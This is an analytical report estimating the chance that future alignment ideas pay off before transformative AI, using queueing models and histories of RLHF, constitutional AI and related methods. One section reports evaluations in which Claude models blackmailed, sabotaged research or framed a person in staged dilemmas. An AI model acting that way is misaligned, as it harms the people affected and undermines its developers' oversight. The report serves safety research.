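# The chance that alignment ideas not yet proposed will pay off before transformative AI

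## What counts as an idea paying off in time

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting text, which does not by itself make them do what a user wants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that a large model can still be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful, and that making it larger does not fix this. The concern grows with more capable systems. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), reserve the word "misalignment" for cases where an AI system knowingly (in a very broad sense of the word) causes harm that its developer did not intend. Their example is a system that confidently gives an answer it has learned is wrong, and the answer passes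 human checking. Misuse, where a person directs the system to do harm, is a separate problem.

Researchers have found methods that help with alignment, but none that solves it, and they will presumably think of more. This report is about the chance that a method nobody has proposed yet will be ready early enough to make safety easier to achieve before AI changes the world on a very large scale. That chance depends heavily on what "easier", "ready" and "before" mean.

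### What safety costs

Safety cost means the compute, labour, delay or lost performance needed to bring an AI system to a given level of safety. Most of the literature calls it the alignment tax. In *Alignment Tax*, markovial warns that the word "tax" can mislead because money is only part of the safety cost.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the burden of aligning a model into lost performance, development effort and delay. He measured lost performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100 percent. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human ratings to follow instructions, took 5 to 20 percent as much effort to develop as GPT-3 itself. The delay from alignment training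 was about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse data and code.

He argued that in a competitive market even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive, since customers can easily switch to a less aligned rival. He made an exception for AI systems that do alignment research, where a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable because they have no customers to lose.

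In May 2026, Anthropic published a clear case of achieving the same safety with fewer resources. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to stop Claude models from misbehaving in staged dilemmas, in which a model pursuing a goal gets the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time. The obvious remedy, training it on examples of an assistant declining very similar opportunities to misbehave, only reduced the rate to 15 percent with about 30 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3 percent, and scaling them up to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent.

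The researchers then tried less direct examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of these matched the result from 85 million, a 28-fold reduction in training data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. However, the token count doesn't include the work of preparing the data. When the researchers skipped one preparation step, in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate went back up to 19 percent.

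Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, got a comparable saving with a different method. They first trained models on synthetic documents explaining the principles the models should follow, then on examples of good behaviour. They needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples for similar results, depending on the model and the type of example. But the documents totalled 41 million tokens, and on one of the two models the advantage disappeared once the ordinary method had enough examples with written-out reasoning.

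### Start dates, end dates and the deadline

The terms below fix what is under discussion.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Alignment idea | A new method or concept for making AI systems behave as intended |
| First proposal | The date of the first public written account of the idea |
| Payoff | The first documented use of the idea in a released leading model, with evidence that it lowered safety cost |
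| Lag (L) | The time from first proposal to payoff; its mean is m |
| Pending idea | An idea that someone has proposed and that has not yet paid off |
| Arrival rate (λ) | The expected number per year of newly proposed ideas that would eventually pay off if they had unlimited time |
| Deadline (T) | The date after which a payoff no longer counts as being in time |
| Mean time left (M) | The average time from now to the deadline under a given forecast |

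Even under these definitions, the lag for InstructGPT can be measured in several ways. The method behind it, training a model on human preferences, was published in 2017. Kube-Dojo's *The Alignment Problem*, a secondary chronology, puts an early version of InstructGPT in OpenAI's developer playground in January 2021. A year later, InstructGPT became the default model for outside developers, as Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported. OpenAI said then that the models had been in beta for more than a year, and called the change the first time its alignment research had reached its product. The lag is therefore three to four years if the playground version counts as a release, and four to five if only the default does. Counting from 2020, when OpenAI researchers applied the method to summarising text, gives two years or less.

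A difference of one year can determine whether an idea pays off in time. In a hypothetical case, someone proposes an idea at the start of 2027 and the deadline is the end of 2030. The idea pays off in time if it takes the shorter of the two lags counted from 2017, but not if it takes the longer one.

Companies can also use an idea before they write about it. Anthropic had already used the methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe in Claude models released before their post appeared. The lag counted from the post is therefore negative, so it can't measure how long the work took. It can also be unclear what counts as the same idea. Li and colleagues ran their main safety tests on Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so their experiments offer evidence of lower cost but not of use in a leading model. But Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trains Claude on documents about its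 constitution, the company's written principles for Claude, which is a very similar method. Whether the idea that Li and colleagues tested has paid off or is still pending depends on how strictly we define the same idea.

Estimates of how long medical research takes to pay off depend on when the clock starts and stops. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on the delay between health research and its use, and found few that they could compare because nearly every study used different start and end points. One study of AIDS trials found a median of 2.6 years from registering a trial to completing it, and 5.5 years from registration to publication. Three other studies each estimated 17 years from research to clinical practice, but *How long does biomedical research take* notes that they measured different, if overlapping, parts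 of the process.

The deadline, transformative AI, is harder to pin down than the lag. The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed definition lists several ways AI could count as transformative. AI could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs, or over half of all wages, in 2016, at about the cost of hiring people. Or an AI-based technology, such as autonomous weapons, could drive the transition directly. AI could easily meet these criteria years apart, so the deadline depends on which one is used.

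Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blames this on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a much smaller change. He plotted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history, and the industrial revolution affected them far more than the Black Death or either world war did. He also notes that the effects of AI might be more or less locked in well before they become visible. Alignment ideas would have less time to pay off if the deadline is when the effects are locked in rather than when they become visible.

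Forecasters mostly date milestones narrower than "transformative AI", and the deadline also depends on which milestone is chosen. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed it would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. An idea that pays off during those 1.5 years would miss a deadline set at the first milestone but meet one set at the second.

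### One idea, any idea, or alignment as a whole

People who ask whether new alignment ideas will come in time may mean any of three things.

The single-idea question is whether a particular future idea that would pay off given unlimited time will do so before the deadline. It excludes the many proposals that never work.

The chance that at least one such idea pays off in time can be far higher than the chance that a particular one does, because there are many tries. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty ideas each have a 10 percent chance. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one idea pays off would be 88 percent. But all twenty face the same deadline. Suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance that the deadline comes too early for every idea, and that otherwise each has an independent 20 percent chance. Each idea still has a 10 percent chance overall,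 but the chance that at least one pays off is now only 49 percent. The odds for a single idea are therefore not enough to calculate the odds for at least one, because the result also depends on how much the ideas' chances are linked.

The success question is whether alignment as a whole works out, and its answer can differ from the answers to the other two questions. An idea can pay off while alignment as a whole still falls short. OpenAI reported that human raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, which is a payoff by most standards. Yet the results suggested that InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and Axios quoted the description "far from fully aligned". Alignment could also succeed without any new idea, if known methods turn out to be enough. The post *How hard a problem is alignment* asks whether the field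 will be done in time and answers "Very likely not". That may well be right, but a new idea could still make safety easier to achieve along the way. A model of how often ideas arrive and how long they take to pay off can address the single-idea and at-least-one questions, but the success question also depends on how hard alignment is, which can't be determined by counting ideas.

### Searching for new ideas or developing known ones

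Someone with a few years of research time can look for new ideas, or take existing ones and test them, make them cheaper and get them into products. If transformative AI is close compared with the usual lag between an idea and its use, most new ideas will come too late, and developing known ones is the better choice. Looking for new ideas seems much more attractive if transformative AI is decades away.

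Shah and colleagues make this choice openly. They find it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030, so they concentrate on protections that developers can quickly add to current training methods. They think approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees might be better but may not be ready in time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, similarly argues that detailed plans relying on "shovel-ready techniques" are most valuable if AI research becomes fully automated soon, while a later date gives people more time to improve their conceptual understanding. The note suggests that work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover has the most leverage if full automation is two to ten years away. It advises people who can do the work themselves to focus on the near end of that range, and funders on the far end, because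 large sums take time to spend well.

A simple argument for putting the near term first is that work that matters only under a short deadline has to happen now, while work for a long one can wait. Forethought accepts only part of this, since some slow work loses value when people put it off. The search for new ideas seems to be an example. An idea's lag starts when somebody proposes it, so putting off the search for three years may delay the payoff by about three years.

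Some alignment researchers argue that the deadline hardly affects whether people should keep looking for new ideas. They estimate that building the best current idea into a model, testing it and releasing it takes at most about 18 months, so the search should continue unless the decisive period is nearer than that. But this estimate only covers an idea that is already good enough to use. The full lag between proposing an idea and using it also includes the years the idea takes to mature. If the whole process takes five years, searching for new ideas stops being a good bet about five years before the deadline, so the lag is worth measuring.

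An idea with a small chance of arriving in time could still be worth pursuing if it would cut the cost of safety thirtyfold. Some researchers also think that an idea still unfinished when transformative AI arrives keeps part of its value.

No one appears to have published an estimate of this probability, either that a particular idea will pay off in time or that at least one will. The nearest published models treat safety research as accumulating smoothly. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing between customers, capabilities research and safety research. The safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe. In the paper's main scenario, that chance halves every 2.9 months if all computing goes to safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) has a similar structure, and in one worked example a year of safety research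 reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Neither figure is a measurement. Gan writes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in such units, and fits the scenario to the AI Futures Project's judgments instead.

In those models, each additional month of safety research adds some protection. But an idea that takes four years to pay off does not pay off in time if transformative AI arrives after three. The calculation below is therefore new, though its parts are standard: a random process for the arrival of ideas, a distribution of possible lags between an idea and its payoff, and a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

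## The model: ideas arrive, then take time to be put to use

A new alignment idea pays off in time only if two steps finish before transformative AI arrives. First, somebody has to propose it, which could happen next month or in thirty years. Then researchers and companies need time to develop it and get it into a released model. Nobody can schedule either step, so the calculation uses the average time each takes and how much individual cases vary around that average.

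### Random arrivals at a steady average rate

The standard model of unscheduled events is a Poisson process, in which events happen at a steady average rate but each comes at a random moment, regardless of when the others came. *Poisson Processes*, a textbook chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare, defines the process by the gaps between events, which are independent draws from an exponential distribution. Short gaps are the most common, and longer ones are steadily rarer. If useful alignment ideas arrive at a rate of λ = 0.1 a year, the average gap is ten years, but about one gap in ten is shorter than a year and more than a third are longer than ten years.

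The exponential distribution is memoryless. If the expected wait for a useful idea is ten years, it is still ten years after a decade without one. Many waits aren't like this, as the chapter shows with buses. If a bus comes exactly every 16 minutes, someone who has waited 15 minutes knows it will arrive within a minute. But if the bus often breaks down, having waited 15 minutes suggests that there is still a long wait ahead. A long period without useful alignment ideas could likewise mean that one is due soon or that the next is far off. The memoryless case lies between these two.

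The chance of at least one event in a period follows from the expected number of events. Divide the period into many very short slices, each with a tiny, independent chance of an event. The chance that nothing happens in the whole period is the product of the chances that nothing happens in each slice. As the slices get shorter, this product approaches e^(−x), where x is the expected number of events and e is about 2.718. So:

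chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−x)

When the expected number is 1, the chance of at least one event is 63 percent, because sometimes two or three events happen and sometimes none do.

Most proposals never work, but the model can leave out the failures and let λ count only the ideas that would pay off with unlimited time. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers propose 50 methods a year and that one in 500 would eventually pay off. If each proposal has that same chance regardless of its timing and of the other proposals, the useful ones form their own Poisson process, with a rate of 50/500 = 0.1 a year, which is independent of the process formed by the useless ones. MIT OpenCourseWare calls this "splitting".

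### Adding the lag

Suppose for now that the deadline is exactly τ years away. An idea that somebody proposes t years from now has τ − t years left in which to pay off. Write G(u) for the chance that a lag is no longer than u years. In a short interval dt, researchers propose λ dt useful ideas on average, and a fraction G(τ − t) of them pay off in time. Adding up all the intervals between now and the deadline gives:

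expected payoffs by the deadline = λ × (the integral of G(u) from 0 to τ)

Queueing theorists call this a queue with infinitely many servers. Customers arrive at random, service starts immediately, and each customer leaves when their service ends. Here the customers are ideas, the service is development and the departures are payoffs. At any given time, the number of ideas that have paid off and the number still in development each follow a Poisson distribution. Foley (1986), in *Stationary Poisson departure processes from non-stationary queues*, recalls the more general result that departures from such a queue form a Poisson process even if the arrival rate varies. The rule for at least one event therefore applies to payoffs too.

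The model assumes infinitely many servers, so no idea has to wait for researchers or engineers. This assumption is harmless when useful ideas are rare. If they came every few months, a company could develop only some of them at once, and the formula's answer would be too high because the rest would have to wait.

The simplest choice for the lag is another exponential distribution, with mean m. Then G(u) = 1 − e^(−u/m), and the integral gives:

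expected payoffs by the deadline = λ[τ − m(1 − e^(−τ/m))]

The first term, λτ, is the expected number of ideas proposed before the deadline. The subtracted term, λm(1 − e^(−τ/m)), is how many of those are expected to be still pending when the deadline arrives. If the deadline is distant, this term levels off at λm, so the lag reduces the total by about m years' worth of ideas. Neither term includes ideas already pending today, because the question is about ideas nobody has proposed yet.

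The table works through a case with λ = 0.1 a year and m = 3 years. Both inputs are illustrative.

| Years to the deadline (τ) | Expected ideas proposed | Expected payoffs | Chance of at least one payoff | The same chance with no lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 23% | 39% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 51% | 63% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 82% | 86% |

The lag hardly changes the chance of a payoff with a 20-year deadline, but it removes more than four fifths of that chance with a one-year deadline. When τ is much smaller than m, the expected number of payoffs is close to λτ²/(2m), so it grows with the square of the time left. Doubling the time doubles the number of ideas people propose and roughly doubles each idea's chance of paying off in time. In the worked case, going from half a year to a year multiplies the expected payoffs by 3.8, while going from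 ten years to twenty multiplies them by 2.4.

The square comes from assuming an exponential lag, which may overstate the chance of a payoff before a short deadline. With a mean lag of three years, 28 percent of useful ideas would pay off within a year of first being proposed. Suppose instead that development has two consecutive stages, each exponential with a mean of 1.5 years. The mean lag is still three years, but very quick payoffs are rarer because both stages have to be quick. The chance of at least one payoff drops from 1.5 to 0.5 percent for a one-year deadline and from 23 to 20 percent for a five-year one, and stays at 82 percent for a twenty-year one. The shape of the lag distribution therefore matters much more for close deadlines than for distant ones.

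The closest precedent for this model is Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), which collected 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 settled and 84 still open. They simulated conjectures arriving as a Poisson process, each followed by a random wait for a proof. An exponential wait with a mean of 100 years fitted about as well as three more complicated distributions, and they had too little data to tell the four apart. They also suspected that many conjectures were missing, especially ones that took from a few years to a few decades to prove, because a conjecture usually has to resist proof for a long time or play a notable role to become famous. The record of alignment ideas is much shorter and probably has gaps too, so the model uses an exponential lag for convenience, and data won't confirm that choice soon.

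Their forecast is also a warning about how to use a memoryless wait. They put the chance of a solution to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, by 2024 at 41 percent. They don't show the working, but a mean wait of 100 years gives 41 percent over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was first stated. The problem was still open in 2012, so with a memoryless wait only the remaining twelve years should count, which gives 11 percent. Likewise, if the lag for alignment ideas is exponential, the years an idea has already spent pending don't bring its payoff any closer.

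### One idea against an uncertain deadline

The single-idea question is simpler. Somebody proposes a useful idea today, and it either pays off before the deadline or doesn't. Suppose that the lag is exponential with mean m, that the time to the deadline is exponential with mean M, and that the two are independent. In any short interval dt before either has happened, the idea pays off with probability dt/m and the deadline arrives with probability dt/M. The chance that the payoff comes first is its share of the combined rate:

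chance of paying off in time = (1/m) / (1/m + 1/M) = M/(M + m)

With a mean lag of three years, the chance is 25 percent if the mean time left is one year, 50 percent if it is three and 77 percent if it is ten. The chance depends only on the ratio of M to m, not on λ, the rate at which ideas arrive.

An exponential deadline is also memoryless, so an idea proposed in five years will have the same chance of paying off in time if the deadline hasn't passed by then. On average, λM useful ideas arrive before the deadline, so the expected number of payoffs is λM × M/(M + m), or 0.77 with λ = 0.1, M = 10 and m = 3.

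Taken literally, an exponential deadline implies that transformative AI is most likely to arrive right away and that the expected time left never shrinks. Most people's forecasts instead peak some years ahead. For a forecast of any shape, a computer can calculate the chance for a single idea by averaging 1 − e^(−T/m) over all the possible deadlines T. M also has to be the mean, while many forecasters publish medians. An exponential forecast with a mean of ten years has a median of about seven.

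### Why to average probabilities and not dates

Replacing an uncertain deadline with its average date can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a single idea has a mean lag of three years. If the deadline is exactly ten years away, the idea has a 96 percent chance of being put to use in time. If the deadline is exponentially distributed with a mean of ten years, the chance is 77 percent. The chance is lower because a deadline later than ten years can add at most 4 percentage points, while a much earlier one can subtract far more.

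The same thing happens with the chance of at least one payoff. Suppose in the worked case that the deadline is equally likely to be one year or twenty years away. The two chances are 1.5 and 82 percent, which average 42 percent, while using the average date of 10.5 years gives 53 percent. For near deadlines, the error goes the other way. If the deadline is equally likely to be one or three years away, the right answer is 6.0 percent, and the average date of two years gives 5.3 percent. In the worked case the chance rises faster and faster with τ until just under five years, and more and more slowly after that, so using the average date gives an answer that is too low on the first stretch and too high on the second.

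The expected number of payoffs can be averaged over deadlines, but putting that average into 1 − e^(−x) overstates the chance of at least one payoff. With an exponential deadline ten years away on average, the expected number is 0.77, which would suggest a 54 percent chance. The correct figure is about 39 percent. Most of the expected payoffs come from cases where the deadline is late. Those cases may have two or three payoffs, and the extra ones don't help in the cases where the deadline is early. The same problem arises with the twenty ideas that all face one deadline.

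*Safety timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is an earlier attempt to compare two uncertain dates. At a meeting in London, fourteen people drew their forecasts for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) on a whiteboard. Only a few had a forecast for when researchers would solve alignment, and those forecasts ended in 2037, fifteen years after the meeting. The post represents these alignment forecasts as a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years. It then proposes sampling dates from that curve and from the AGI forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, to see which comes first.

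Comparing samples is the right way to handle two uncertain dates, but this bell curve puts about 7 percent of its weight on dates that had already passed when the group met. Also, a single date for "solving alignment" can be used to answer the success question but not the questions about individual ideas.

### Clusters and changing rates

The formulas assume that ideas arrive independently, but a new kind of model or a sudden rush of funding could produce several useful ideas at once. Economists have argued for decades over whether major innovations come in waves. Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, tested several precise definitions of clustering on a historical series of basic innovations. The data supported only the weakest one, overdispersion, which means that the yearly counts vary more than they would under a steady Poisson process. This is evidence against independent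 arrivals at a constant rate, but it doesn't support the idea that innovations come in large waves.

If ideas arrive in clusters, the expected number of payoffs stays the same, but the chance of at least one falls. Suppose useful ideas always come in pairs, one pair every twenty years on average, so λ is still 0.1. If the two ideas in a pair have independent lags, the chance of at least one payoff within five years falls from 23 to 16 percent. If they always pay off together, it falls to 12 percent. Daw, Fralix and Pender (2020) worked out the general case, where customers arrive in batches of varying size. The number of departures is then a sum of many Poisson variables, each scaled by a different amount, and the formula 1 − e^(−x) no longer applies.

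A constant rate is a bigger assumption. *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009) models the rate of discovery as the amount of research multiplied by the ease of finding something new. Research usually grows over time while discovery gets harder, so the rate stays constant only if the two effects cancel out. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) assumes a finite pool of equally difficult things to find. Discoveries come quickly at first, then slow as the pool empties, much as a collector gets more and more duplicates. By contrast, Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2 percent a year, about as fast as the world's population.

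The rate at which ideas arrive could also rise and fall over time. *Cycles in basic innovations* (De Groot and Franses, 2005) fitted cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years to yearly counts of basic innovations from 1764 to 1976. I put little weight on the 61-year cycle because the data cover it only three and a half times.

AI forecasters have met the same difficulty. Davidson's report on AGI timelines for Open Philanthropy makes the chance of success depend on the number of researchers and the amount of computing as well as on time. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that assuming independent trials with a constant chance of success makes sense only over very short periods. The assumption would fit Edison's light bulb experiments, but they took up only a small part of the roughly hundred years between the first incandescent prototype and mass production.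 By that standard, a constant λ is easier to accept for a five-year deadline than for a twenty-year one.

If the rate changes in a known way, λ(t) replaces λ in the integral. Suppose λ starts at 0.1 and grows continuously at 20 percent a year. Compared with a constant rate of 0.1, the expected number of useful ideas proposed within five years rises by 72 percent, but expected payoffs rise by only 50 percent, because most of the extra ideas come late and have little time left. The chance of at least one payoff rises from 23 to 32 percent. If λ shrinks at the same pace, the chance falls to 17 percent. *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue* describes the same delay in queues, where the number of customers in service follows the arrival rate with a time lag. AI assistance could both change λ and shorten the lag, so modeling it would require changing more than one input.

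### Ideas that build on or replace others

Perhaps the most important objection to the simple model is that some ideas are no use until others exist. This objection underlies an old argument about how close alignment research is to success. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that actually work. He thinks that with this textbook, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares these ideas to ReLU, a very simple function that replaced the more complicated sigmoid inside neural networks. In the model's terms, he expects a short lag and a very low λ.

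Some readers have replied that simple insights are a matter of luck, so even if one takes decades on average and only a few years are left, there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that somebody finds it in time. This is the reasoning behind the Poisson model, which gives 15 percent for an average wait of thirty years with five years left. Others answered that a clean solution would need several insights, which would make the chance much lower.

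Suppose a payoff needs two ideas, and nobody can propose the second until somebody has proposed the first. Each takes ten years to arrive on average, and the usual three-year lag starts once both exist. The chance of a payoff within twenty years falls from 82 to 50 percent. Within five years it falls from 23 to under 4 percent, and within one year from 1.5 percent to about one in 2,000. The proportional drop is largest when time is short, because every step then has to go unusually fast.

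But earlier ideas can also help later ones. For example, OpenAI's alignment team needed less time for later models because it could reuse data and code. If one payoff makes the next easier, λ rises and m falls as the field matures, and the simple model is too pessimistic about distant deadlines. I'm not sure which effect is stronger for alignment, because that depends on whether the useful ideas still missing would improve methods that already work or be parts of something that doesn't exist yet.

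Different ideas can also serve the same purpose. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) used large-scale citation data to test the sociologist Robert Merton's view that most discoveries would have happened without the particular person who made them. It suggests that breakthroughs come in multiples, meaning that several pieces of work could have served the same function. It infers this from citation patterns across science, so it is only indirect evidence about alignment. If the same holds in alignment, a count of promising proposals overstates λ, because two versions of one idea aren't two separate chances of success. But it would also mean that an idea one group overlooks is likely to occur to another.

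Replacement can also delay payoffs, because a company may drop a half-developed idea and start again when a better one appears. In the extreme case, the newest useful idea always replaces the pending one and none of the earlier work carries over. With λ = 0.1, the chance of a payoff within five years then falls only from 23 to 21 percent, since two useful ideas are seldom pending at once. With λ = 1, it falls from 92 to 72 percent. Replacement also means a second payoff may be worth much less than the first if both ideas remove the same cost. The expected number of payoffs is then a poor guide to how much cheaper safety becomes, even if the chance of at least one payoff is correct.

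### The arrival rate as an input

Nobody can measure λ directly from past ideas. We won't know for years whether recent ideas will pay off, and the count also depends on which proposals are treated as the same idea. Even a perfect count would be a poor guide to the next ten years if the easy ideas have already been found or the field has grown.

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains one way to estimate an unknown rate. The framework, which Davidson applied to AGI, treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. It starts with a guess at the chance in the first year and lowers the estimate after each year without a success. Somebody could apply it to alignment ideas, but so few payoffs are on record that the answer would depend mostly on the starting guess.

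It seems better to leave λ as an input and try a wide range of values. With m = 3 and a five-year deadline, the chance of at least one payoff is 2.5 percent for λ = 0.01, 23 percent for λ = 0.1 and 92 percent for λ = 1. When λ is small, the chance is nearly proportional to it, so a guess that is ten times too high gives an answer almost ten times too high. If λ is uncertain, we should average the probabilities, as we do for an uncertain deadline, instead of averaging λ first. For example, if λ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the chance of at least one payoff within twenty years is 56 percent, while using the average λ of 0.1 would give 82 percent.

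## How long past alignment ideas took to reach released models

The lag between an alignment idea's first proposal and its use in a released model can be traced through dates, unlike the rate at which new ideas arrive. At least six ideas have made it into a released model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people prefer. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, so AI feedback replaces much of the human feedback. Deliberative alignment trains a model to consult its developer's safety rules while it reasons in writing before answering. Constitutional classifiers are separate programs that read a conversation as it happens and block dangerous content. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into many simpler signals, some of which people can interpret, so auditors can look for signs of trouble before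 a release. Inoculation prompting gives a model permission, during training only, to behave badly in a specific way, so that the behaviour doesn't become a general habit.

| Idea | First proposal | First working demonstration | First use in a released leading model | Lag | Change in safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2015 | 2017 (games and simulated robots), 2019 (language models) | January or November 2022 (OpenAI) | 6 to 8 years | Raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to one with 175 billion |
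| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | December 2022 | March 2023 (Claude) | About 3 months | Less human labelling, no comparable figure |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | December 2024 | By December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) | Zero or negative | No comparable figure |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | January 2025 | May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | Under 4 months | Extra compute of 23.7% in the first version, about 1% in its successor |
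| Sparse autoencoders in audits | December 2022 | 2023 | 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Nearly 3 years | No comparable figure |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | October 2025 | Late 2025 (Claude) | Weeks | No comparable figure |

The dates in the rows for deliberative alignment, sparse autoencoders and inoculation prompting are provisional and need checking against the original papers and the system cards (the safety reports that companies publish with new models) before anyone fits a distribution to them. Classifiers mainly prevent misuse, which Shah and colleagues distinguish from misalignment, but they have the best cost figures of the six. Humans proposed all of these ideas, so the lags may not apply to methods that AI agents find.

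### Human feedback, step by step

RLHF has the best-documented history because Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, recounted it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he dates his first post on the topic to 2015.

Christiano's *Efficient feedback*, an early, undated Arbital post, contains the central idea. A system that learns by imitating human answers gets no credit for a good answer that no human gave. It could learn from people's scores of its own answers instead, but the answers change as it learns, so people would have to keep scoring. Christiano suggested training a second program to predict the human scores and using its predictions to train the first. He also considered asking people to compare answers, since comparisons stay useful as the system improves, while absolute scores need constant adjustment. He called the approach very straightforward but suspected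 it would be hard to make work well.

For the next two years, the main obstacle was skepticism. Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in the deeper problems he expected the method to run into. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered a cheap version with an algorithm in place of the human judges, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing.

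*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, described a system that learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots from human feedback. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the one they preferred. The system needed feedback on less than 1 percent of its interactions. Christiano and colleagues gave a figure of about 0.1 percent in another version of the abstract, and said about an hour of human time was enough to teach a complex new behaviour. In a post for OpenAI, Amodei, Christiano and Ray showed a simulated robot doing a backflip it had learned from feedback. It was much more elegant than the backflip they got from a hand-written reward formula.

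The next obstacle was the language models. In mid-2017, Christiano and Alec Radford tried the method on an LSTM, the type of neural network most used for text before the transformer. The results didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had planned to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and says this was about 2.5 times too optimistic. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which completed its first project in 2019. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure for large language models because colleagues were still developing GPT-2. A follow-up project on summarising text then improved the method until it seemed ready for production.

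Turning it into a product took one to two more years. Ouyang and colleagues needed examples of instructions written by people, but GPT-3's customers rarely wrote any because GPT-3 wasn't good at following them. The team paid contractors to write the first prompts, then offered early InstructGPT models in the developer playground and used the prompts customers typed there to train later models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs, and the ranking data covered some 33,000 prompts.

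### When the clock starts and stops

Ouyang and colleagues say they trained these early playground models only on demonstrations (answers written by people), so the models had not yet learned from human preferences. The playground release of January 2021 is therefore a poor candidate for the first use of RLHF, and for the end date.

RLHF may have reached a widely available OpenAI model even later than January 2022, when InstructGPT became the default. In the comments on his history, Christiano contrasts "the supervised tuning done in text-davinci-002" with the RLHF in its successor, text-davinci-003. If the January default, which preceded both models, also had only supervised tuning, the first widely available OpenAI language model with full RLHF was text-davinci-003, released in November 2022.

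The time RLHF took to reach released models depends heavily on the start date chosen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) describes RLHF as building on earlier work on preference-based reinforcement learning, which goes back to about 2011.

| Start date | Years to January 2022 | Years to November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-based reinforcement learning, about 2011 | 10 to 11 | 11 to 12 |
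| Christiano's first post, 2015 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 |
| Games and simulated robots, June 2017 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| First language-model project, 2019 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Summarising text, 2020 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 |

The first public written account dates the idea to 2015. Someone could reasonably argue for 2011, because learning from comparisons was already the core of the earlier work. The later dates instead measure how long it takes to turn a working method into a product. The one to two years between the summarising project and the January 2022 default fit some researchers' estimate of about 18 months for building a mature idea into a model.

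Three mean lags taken from the same case give different chances of a single idea paying off in time. If the deadline is exponentially distributed with a mean of five years, chosen for illustration, the chance is 77 percent with a mean lag of 1.5 years, 52 percent with 4.6 years, and 43 percent with 6.5 years.

### Did human feedback make safety cheaper?

RLHF clearly made models better at doing what users asked. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, though the smaller model needs less than a hundredth of the computing per word. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues also reported results closer to safety. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 41 percent. When they asked both models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced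 about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.

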